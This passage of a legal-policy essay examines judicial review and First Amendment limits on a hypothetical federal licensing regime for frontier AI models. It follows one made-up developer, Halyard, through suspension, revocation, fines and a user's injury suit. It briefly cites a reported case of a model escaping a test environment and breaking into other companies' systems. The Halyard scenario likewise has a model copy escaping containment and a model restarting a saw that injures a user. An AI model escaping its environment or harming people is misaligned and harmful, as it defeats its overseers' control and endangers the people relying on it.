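| 30 days to appeal after notice | Yes, with possible exceptions for good reason | High |
| Substantial-evidence review of facts | Yes | High |
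| Strong deference to technical forecasts | Yes, if the tribunal explains them | High |
| Only parties may appeal | Yes | High |
| Attacks on the tribunal's structure go straight to the D.C. Circuit | Probably | Medium |
| No challenge to an unappealed refusal in a later suit | Probably, if the law is explicit | Medium |
| Classified evidence withheld from the developer but not the judges | Probably, with an unclassified explanation | Medium |
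| No review of facts | Doubtful, especially for revocations | Medium |
| No stays in any case | Doubtful | Medium |
| Courts must accept the tribunal's reading of the law | Doubtful | Medium |
| No review of whether the tribunal exceeded its powers | Probably not | Medium |
| No review of constitutional claims | No | High |

Courts usually interpret an excessive limit on judicial review narrowly and hear the claim anyway, as in *Robison*, *Webster* and *Ralls*. They seldom strike the limit down, but they can hold it unconstitutional if its wording leaves no room for a narrow reading. The Supreme Court did so in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), after Congress had stopped prisoners at Guantánamo Bay from asking federal judges to rule on their detention.

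A law that tried to bar all review of license decisions could therefore leave the government worse off. The parties might spend a year arguing over whether any court could hear the case. If the developer won that argument, the case would probably begin in a district court, and the D.C. Circuit would hear it only on appeal.

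## When a developer claims that the license restrains speech

Language models mostly produce text, so a developer that loses its license may say that the government has censored it. The public-rights doctrine determines only who may decide a dispute first, so calling the license a public right does not answer that complaint. The First Amendment limits the reasons the government may give for refusing a license. It can also require a court to rule faster and review the evidence more closely than Article III requires.

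### The film censors of Maryland

A prior restraint forbids speech until an official permits it. England's Printing Act of 1662 made printers submit every work to an official, who could suppress anything he found "heretical, seditious, schismatical, or offensive". In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court called such licensing laws the core abuse that the First Amendment targeted.

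The main modern case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Freedman, a Baltimore theater operator, showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to Maryland's censorship board. Maryland convicted him, though it conceded that the film would have received a license. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the board had no deadline, and a theater that lost before it had to sue and persuade a judge while the film could not be shown. One distributor had waited four months for a first court ruling and six to win on appeal. Justice Brennan wrote that "the censor's business is to censor", and noted that Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case.

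Under *Freedman*, a state may require theaters to submit films in advance only if the law makes the censor issue the license or go to court within a short, fixed period. Any ban before the court rules must also be as brief as possible. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film, and the court must decide promptly. Justice Brennan's model was a New York law on obscene books that gave the parties a hearing within a day and a ruling two days later.

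The hardest requirement for an AI tribunal to meet is that a court must make the final decision. Brennan thought a censor might be less sensitive to free speech than a court, which is "part of an independent branch of government". Maryland's state judges did not have Article III's protections, so *Freedman* does not strictly require life tenure. But the D.C. Circuit considers even the Tax Court part of the executive branch, so a ruling by the AI tribunal probably would not satisfy the requirement.

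The delay before a court hears the case is also a problem. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Chicago ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days of administrative steps before the city went to court. The example statute gives the regulator 30 days to decide on a deployment license. If the tribunal then took 60 days, the case would not reach a court for about three months.

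### Licenses that do not judge content

The U.S. Supreme Court has since relaxed these rules for licenses that do not depend on what the applicant says. Dallas required licenses for sexually oriented businesses, including bookstores and video stores. In *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas* (1990), the Court held the scheme invalid for businesses engaged in protected speech, but no majority agreed on the necessary safeguards. Justice O'Connor, writing for three justices, required a deadline for the city's decision and the availability of prompt judicial review. She did not require the city to go to court or carry the burden of proof, because its officials checked applicants' general qualifications and did not judge particular books, and because applicants whose whole business depended on the license had a strong incentive to sue. Three other justices would have required all of *Freedman*'s safeguards.

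Dallas had given its police chief 30 days to approve a license, but the health, fire and building inspectors who also had to approve the premises had no deadline. An AI law would repeat that mistake if the regulator's 30 days did not include the time that outside evaluators spend testing the model.

In *Thomas*, the justices went further and unanimously upheld an ordinance that let Chicago refuse a permit without going to court. The ordinance required a permit for park events with more than 50 people, and a group that wanted to hold rallies for legal marijuana had objected to the lack of a court proceeding. None of the grounds for refusal concerned what a speaker might say, and picnickers and soccer players needed permits too. One ground was that the event posed an unreasonable danger to health or safety. But the Court said that a neutral permit system still needs adequate standards and effective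 judicial review, because officials with too much discretion could favor some speakers.

In *City of Littleton v. Z. J. Gifts D-4* (2004), a Colorado city licensed adult businesses using eight criteria, such as whether the applicant had paid its taxes. The U.S. Supreme Court said that applicants are entitled to a prompt court decision, not just a prompt chance to sue. Ordinary court procedures can provide a prompt decision if the criteria are objective and unrelated to content.

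The government would compare an AI license to Chicago's park permit, since the threshold of 10²⁷ operations covers weather models as well as chatbots. The comparison is far from perfect, because Chicago was managing its own parks. In *Littleton*, Justice Breyer also relied on the fact that some shops would qualify, so a buyer could still find any given book somewhere, whereas nobody could lawfully use a model that the regulator refused to license. It is also much harder to judge whether a safeguard against cyberattacks is adequate than whether a shop has paid its taxes.

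### Code and weights

How strictly a court applies these cases may depend on which part of frontier AI the law restricts. Source code, the human-readable form of a program, has a good claim to protection. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper explaining it, but arms-export rules required a license. A federal district court agreed with him that software can be speech, and a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999. *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, as Mark and Scher point out. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

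That qualification has mattered in later cases. Mark and Scher list several in which courts upheld restrictions on software, including an indictment for exporting a program that simulated nuclear reactions. Some of those courts doubted that the software was speech, but they agreed that the government could regulate its function.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not its weights. Engineers read and discuss algorithms, but nobody discusses trillions of weights individually. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, which on their reading the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) also treats weights mainly as instructions to a machine.

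The fact that people can't read model weights is a weak reason to conclude that they aren't speech. People can't read a digital music file either, but a ban on distributing protest songs in that format would restrict speech. A better reason is that a music file reproduces a song someone chose to record, while weights produce whatever a user asks for, including working attacks on computers. The digital-rights group EFF, which fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s, objects to treating models as mere tools. It responded to the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models by arguing that freedom of expression requires access to such software.

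### Outputs, research and training

Courts have said very little about whether model outputs are speech. The leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, followed the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had exchanged intimate messages with a companion chatbot. *The Listener's First Amendment* reports that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive speech but would not yet rule that the chatbot's messages were speech. The case then settled, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons 2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* reports that a case against OpenAI is still at an early stage.

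Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people have a right to receive information whatever its source, so AI output can be protected even if machines have no rights. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without asking whether its foreign authors had rights. Barthold also argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's goals and design its guardrails. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court recognized similar choices by social media companies that decide which posts to show. If Barthold is right, a regulator that demands different guardrails is overriding the developer's editorial choices. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) likewise rejects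 the comparison with drug approval, because it considers models more like publishing than like drugs.

Critics answer that speech needs a speaker, and *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that a model intends nothing, so its outputs are not speech and users have no speech right to receive them. Salib (2024) also denies that outputs are protected speech, but accepts that the First Amendment applies less strictly when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves choices about content to an AI tool.

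The argument about listeners seems the stronger of Barthold's two, because it works even if no one at the company foresaw a particular answer. A cautious drafter should assume that courts will protect many outputs.

Published research is the clearest case of speech, and a licensing law should exempt it. The government lost its 1971 attempt to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers because it could not meet the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would face a test of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They found only one case of a court blocking publication of nuclear secrets, a 1979 order against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information.

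Training a model does not by itself communicate anything. But the government can suppress speech by restricting what people need to produce it, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink. A training license that depends on computing power and protection against theft should survive this objection, but one that depends on which books the developer trains on might not.

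### Weapons and politics

Suppose the regulator's published standards let it refuse a license on two grounds. The first is that the model, in a standard test, substantially improves a non-expert's ability to complete key steps toward a biological weapon. The second is that the model tends to produce "divisive" political content.

The political criterion is content-based, meaning that it depends on the message. A court would therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The criterion would almost certainly fail that test. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. Salib's approach would probably not save the criterion either, just as a city's power to limit the volume of all loudspeakers does not let it silence only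 those that criticize the mayor.

Officials already pressure companies over chatbots' political answers. FIRE, a free-speech group, describes a dispute in which an official complained that a chatbot's ranking defied "objective facts". Nobody sued, but FIRE thinks the threat pressured the company to change its answers. According to the James Madison Institute, China's system started as a light registration requirement, but regulators began withholding approval from models until they were satisfied with the models' ideological alignment.

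The weapons criterion concerns what a user can do with the model's help. The model could write an essay in favor of biological weapons and still pass. A court might therefore find the rule content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial relationship to an important government interest. The government would very likely meet that test.

But the help usually consists of text, and Mark and Scher accept that a court might call the rule content-based. They think it could survive strict scrutiny anyway, based on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress ban a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without proof that an attack was imminent. *Holder* helps a regulator but isn't decisive, because it concerned help given in coordination with those organizations, while a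 model that answers anyone's questions is closer to a published book.

*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) similarly distinguishes general bomb-making instructions from a guide to blowing up a specific building. Actions are easier to regulate than either kind of speech. Tone's example is an OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. A standard that measures whether a model can break in this way has little to do with speech.

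The weapons test could still suppress too much speech if developers passed it by making their models refuse every question about viruses. The standard should therefore specify the dangerous steps, exempt ordinary science and let the developer choose the safeguard. For example, restricting a hazardous feature to verified laboratories might work without stopping anyone else from learning biology.

### A statute that works under either reading

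The drafter cannot know in advance how a court will classify the license, and the two lines of cases call for different procedures.

| Question | Neutral, objective license | License that judges content |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes to court after a refusal? | The developer | The regulator |
| Who has to persuade the judge? | The developer | The regulator |
| What if the regulator misses its deadline? | The developer may appeal at once | The developer may deploy |
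| What if the court is slow? | The refusal stays in force | The refusal lapses on a fixed date |

The example statute's published standards and deadlines fit the neutral reading, as long as the D.C. Circuit decides appeals promptly. The statute should also forbid the regulator to consider political views expressed in a model's output. But it treats a missed deadline as a refusal, which would let a regulator suppress speech by not deciding an application.

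Congress could add a separate procedure for a developer that claims a license refusal depends on the content of its model's output. The regulator would have five days to bring the dispute to a federal district court and would have to prove its case there. The refusal would lapse 30 days later unless the judge upheld it, or found that the regulator was likely to win and briefly extended it. This expiry date would limit the restraint without ordering the judge to rule by a certain day. ARI's blueprint uses a similar expiry date for emergency orders.

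The regulator would then reach court within 35 days of the application, well under the time Chicago took in *Teitel*. The Supreme Court has not set an exact time limit, and *Freedman* suggested that distributors might submit films well before their opening dates. Developers could likewise apply before a planned release, though a late change to the model might restart the tests.

The judge could treat any of the tribunal's findings as evidence but would decide independently whether the First Amendment protected the outputs. Substantial-evidence review would not be enough for that question, because appeals courts examine the record for themselves in free-speech cases.

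An emergency suspension needs the same protection. The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 had no fixed end date. According to speechmap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, the model returned with safety filters whose thresholds the Commerce Department had reviewed, but with no published standard or means of review. The export order restricted access by nationality and did not mention political content, so a court might not have called it censorship. But without a published standard, a developer could not tell whether officials were blocking dangerous instructions or answers they disliked.

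Congress should include these safeguards from the start, because a developer accused of running an unlicensed model might defend itself by attacking the licensing law. The Supreme Court let Freedman challenge the whole censorship procedure even though he had never applied for a license.

Developers would also have an incentive to call every license refusal censorship, because the special procedure puts the burden on the regulator. The district court should therefore be able to send a case back to the tribunal if the refusal rests on something unrelated to speech, such as weak protection against theft of the model's weights.

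## One license dispute followed from application to appeal

Suppose Congress has passed the example statute with the main fixes suggested so far. Under this statute, a fine becomes binding only after a jury rules, injured people sue in the ordinary courts, and a developer can demand a quick review of an emergency suspension. The tribunal's members have the same protection from removal as Tax Court judges, and the D.C. Circuit must expedite appeals. A hypothetical developer, Halyard, applies for a training license on January 3, 2028 (day 0).

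The regulator grants the license on day 60, the last day allowed. Halyard trains its model on 100,000 chips for 120 days, using just over the threshold of 10²⁷ operations. Halyard applies for a deployment license on day 190 and receives it on day 220. The model soon brings in $3 million a day.

On day 260, a copy of the model gets out of a test environment and onto a customer's servers. The regulator suspends the license that day and gives Halyard written notice of what it must repair. Halyard asks for emergency review on day 262, and the tribunal agrees on day 267 that there is an emergency. After a hearing on day 274, the tribunal accepts that a patch has removed the immediate danger and lets the suspension end.

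The patch is incomplete. The regulator's testers get two escapes in 100 attempts, and the published standard allows none. The regulator asks the tribunal on day 281 to revoke the license, and the tribunal does so on day 339. Halyard appeals the next day, requests a stay and leaves the model running while it waits. Its lawyers then explain that requesting a stay does not suspend the revocation, and Halyard shuts the model down after four days. By then the model, which controls the machines in one user's workshop, has restarted a saw that badly injured his hand.

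| Day | Event | Right at stake | Who decides first | Standard in court | When a judge looks at it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (March 3, 2028) | Training license granted | Public right, though open to dispute | Regulator | Substantial evidence, with deference to forecasts | No need; by day 350 after a refusal |
| 220 (August 10) | Deployment license granted | Public right | Regulator | Substantial evidence | No need; by day 510 after a refusal |
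| 260–274 (from September 19) | Suspension | Public right; the license is also property | Regulator, then tribunal | Substantial evidence | Day 297, after the suspension has ended |
| 339 (December 7) | Revocation | Public right; the license is also property | Tribunal | Substantial evidence on facts, de novo on law | Day 370 for a stay, day 540 for a final ruling |
| 400 (February 6, 2029) | Order proposing a $40 million fine for days 340–343 | Right to a jury | Tribunal, without binding effect | New trial | After a suit filed by day 2,226, or never |
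| 420 (February 26) | User sues for $2 million | Private right | State or federal trial court | Ordinary trial | From day 420 |

The dates after a refusal assume that the tribunal takes 60 days and that Halyard uses all of its 30 days to appeal.

### Waiting for the D.C. Circuit

The court dates are based on the timing of a real case. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on March 9, 2026, to review the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, under a law that allows 60 days to file. The court refused a stay 30 days later but ordered "substantial expedition" because Anthropic had raised serious challenges and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to an extract on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judges heard argument 71 days after the petition. They upheld the designation on day 200,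 according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

One case is thin evidence, but this one moved much faster than usual. U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C* puts the D.C. Circuit's median for agency cases at 17.1 months in the year to September 2025. Most of the time Anthropic saved came before the argument, which normally takes place roughly 11 months after filing. The judges then took a little over four months to decide, compared with a median of 5.7 months. Expediting a case therefore mainly shortens the time lawyers have to prepare. Congress could achieve much of this by setting dates for the briefs and the argument, without setting a deadline for the ruling.

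Halyard will probably lose its request for a stay. Under the test in the D.C. Circuit's *No. 26-1049 Order*, it must make a "strong showing" that it is likely to win and prove irreparable harm, and the court also weighs the harm to the government and the public. The regulator can cite two documented escapes. The D.C. Circuit denies about three out of four requests to suspend environmental rules, usually in a sentence or two of standard wording, according to Bloomberg Law's *D.C. Circuit’s Opaque Approach on EPA Rules Perplexes Litigants*. Halyard might therefore wait 30 days for a ruling with almost no explanation. In Anthropic's case, the court avoided deciding whether the review law let it grant a stay, so the example statute should expressly authorize stays.

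Halyard cannot lawfully run its model during the 14-day suspension or the 31 days between the revocation and the ruling on a stay, a total of 45 days without any judicial decision. By the final ruling on day 540, the total time it cannot run the model reaches 215 days. At the court's median pace, it would be about 535 days. These figures exclude the 90 days Halyard spent waiting for its two licenses.

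At $3 million a day, the suspension costs Halyard $42 million, slightly more than the fine. Yet a jury must approve the fine before Halyard pays it, while the suspension will probably end before any judge reviews it. By then, the court might dismiss a challenge as moot, though judges can make an exception for short orders that are likely to recur.

### The fine and the injured user

If the government sues for the fine, the jury decides whether Halyard ran the model without a license. The judge can then set the amount, because the Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987) that the jury right does not extend to the size of a civil penalty. The government has five years to sue, so the case could begin as late as February 2034. Under the hydropower law that the Congressional Research Service describes, an operator has 60 days to pay before the agency may sue. An AI law could copy the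 60-day period and then give the government one year to file.

The statute should also address what happens if the D.C. Circuit restores the license on day 540. Halyard would argue that it had been entitled to a license all along and owed nothing for the four days. To keep developers from ignoring a revocation in the hope of winning on appeal, Congress could provide that a revocation remains in force until a court suspends it or sets it aside, and that a later reversal does not cancel fines for the days before the court acted.

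The injured user will probably have to prove that carelessness caused the saw to restart, not just that Halyard had no license. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical license did not show that he had treated his patient carelessly. Courts in other states may rule differently.

He might also argue that the tribunal's finding about containment binds Halyard, which had a full chance to contest it. Courts sometimes treat an agency's finding as settled, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2015 trademark case, *B&B Hardware v. Hargis*. The example statute should bar this argument in both jury cases. Otherwise a finding that the D.C. Circuit reviewed only for substantial evidence could decide a private claim for damages, and the public-rights doctrine is supposed to keep such claims in the courts.

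### The same dispute after *Sun Valley*

*How a Family Farm's Fight Against H-2A Penalties Could Be a Win*, an article by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, predicted a ruling in late 2026 or, more likely, early 2027. The table shows how three possible rulings would affect the repaired statute and two riskier terms of the original statute: binding fines and compensation ordered by the tribunal.

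| Part of the statute | Broad win for the government | Win tied to immigration | Win for the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| License decisions, including revocation | Survive | Probably survive | Probably survive |
| 14-day suspension | Survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Nonbinding fine | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Order to stop an unlicensed model | Probably survives | Uncertain | Doubtful |
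| Binding fine | Probably survives for license holders | Uncertain | Fails if only judges may award money |
| Compensation ordered by the tribunal | Doubtful | Probably fails | Fails |

If the government won broadly, Congress could make the fine binding without changing any of Halyard's dates. Halyard would then owe $40 million on day 400. If it appealed by day 430, the D.C. Circuit would rule by about day 630 at the pace assumed here. Halyard would get judicial review of the fine years sooner than under the nonbinding design, but it would never get a jury trial.

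Halyard could object that a ruling about license holders does not cover it, because it had no license during the four days. A drafter can answer this in advance by making prompt shutdown after revocation a condition of every license, so that the fine would punish Halyard for breaking a condition it had accepted. A broad ruling might also give the tribunal a slim chance of keeping its power over compensation, since part of the money in *Sun Valley* is back wages for workers. But those wages came from the terms of a federal program, whereas the user's claim is ordinary negligence.

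A Labor Department win on immigration grounds would leave Halyard roughly where it is today, because the D.C. Circuit would still have to choose between the Third Circuit's approach to fines and the Fifth's. The department has given the justices an easy way to write such a ruling by describing the visa scheme as "an immigration-benefits program", a phrase quoted in Atlantic Legal Foundation's *ALF Urges Supreme Court To Limit Purview of Labor Department In-House Court*.

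A win for the farm would not affect the fine either, because a jury already decides it. The revocation would be at risk only if the justices accepted the farm's broadest argument, which concerns remedies that courts traditionally handled. The regulator would then need to use the statute's fallback and ask a federal district judge to end the license. Halyard would go before a judge on day 281 instead of day 370, and it could keep its model running in the meantime unless the judge ordered otherwise. The regulator could take this route only if the fallback applies when a court strikes down the tribunal's powers as well as when the tribunal lacks members.

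### If the fine is binding

Suppose instead that Congress makes the fine payable within 30 days of the tribunal's order. Halyard refuses to pay and argues in the D.C. Circuit that it has a right to a jury. The government answers that running a model without a license was never a common-law offense. The court must follow *Atlas Roofing* while it remains a precedent, so the government might well win there. Halyard would be slightly favored in the Supreme Court, unless *Sun Valley* had been decided strongly in the government's favor. If Halyard won, the government would have to start again before a jury, assuming the statute let it sue.

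A drafter could make this mistake by copying the wrong subsection of the Communications Act, which gives the FCC two ways to seek a fine. The justices approved only one of them in June. Under the other, an administrative law judge or the commission may impose a binding fine after a formal hearing, with limited review by a court of appeals. The commission does not use this second method in practice, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026).

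Small additions to an AI law could have the same effect. The justices did not think that words such as "assess" and "impose" made the carriers' fines binding, because a carrier could ignore a fine without legal consequences. If the AI law charged interest on unpaid fines, or denied new licenses to any developer that owed one, Halyard could argue that the order against it was binding in substance.

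### If no court may review the revocation

Suppose the statute bars courts from reviewing a revocation. Halyard sues in a federal district court on day 340, claiming that the tribunal denied it a fair hearing and exceeded its powers. The government asks the judge to dismiss the case. Halyard would almost certainly get a ruling on the fairness of the hearing and probably one on the tribunal's powers. It might not get one on whether the regulator's testers counted the escapes correctly, which could be its strongest argument.

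A dispute over whether the court may hear the case could take months. Anthropic faced one even though the statute in its case provides for review. The D.C. Circuit told both sides to address its jurisdiction, and Wang (2026), in *Lawfare No Bull*, notes that the judges asked at oral argument whether they could review designations like Anthropic's.

The ban could also backfire on the regulator by sending the case to a faster court. District judges can issue temporary orders within days, so one could put the revocation on hold well before day 370. Anthropic won in California 13 days before the D.C. Circuit denied it a stay.

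### If the safety standard is vague

Suppose the tribunal may revoke a license whenever a model poses "an unacceptable risk", and no rule mentions escapes. Halyard could argue that Congress has given the tribunal its lawmaking power. That claim would probably fail, since the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute on this ground since 1935. It might interest Justice Gorsuch, who wrote separately in *Slaughter* and asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power if it had known presidents would control them.

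Halyard's better argument is that the regulator never told it two escapes in 100 attempts were too many. In *Trinity Broadcasting v. FCC* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set aside the commission's refusal to renew a television license because the station had not had fair notice of how the commission interpreted its rule. Because the regulator didn't write a standard at the start, as it should have, that precedent gives Halyard a good chance of getting its license back, at least until the regulator writes one.

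Its chances would be worse if the regulator relied on national security. In April the D.C. Circuit called the meaning of "supply-chain risk" a novel and difficult question in Anthropic's case, and in September it ruled for the government. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the term and left contractors less certain of what it covers.

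### If the President can fire the members at will

Suppose Congress gives the tribunal's members no protection from removal, and Halyard claims that people who fear for their jobs cannot judge it fairly. The Supreme Court had the same worry in *Wiener*. According to The Regulatory Review, the Court doubted that adjudicators could always act with integrity if they might lose their positions for displeasing the President. But Halyard would probably lose, because after *Slaughter* a court is unlikely to hold that the President's ordinary power to fire officials makes every hearing unfair.

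It would have a stronger case if the President had fired two of its three judges on day 338 and their replacements had revoked the license the next day. Even then, it would need evidence of the reason, and unless there are strong signs of bad faith, courts rarely let a litigant question officials about how they reached a decision. A public threat against the judges might be enough.

A procedural rule would protect Halyard better than this lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still set quorum requirements for commissions after *Slaughter*. The example statute could require the three members assigned to a case to decide it themselves. Firing one would then stop the tribunal from ruling, and the regulator would have to take the revocation to a federal district judge.
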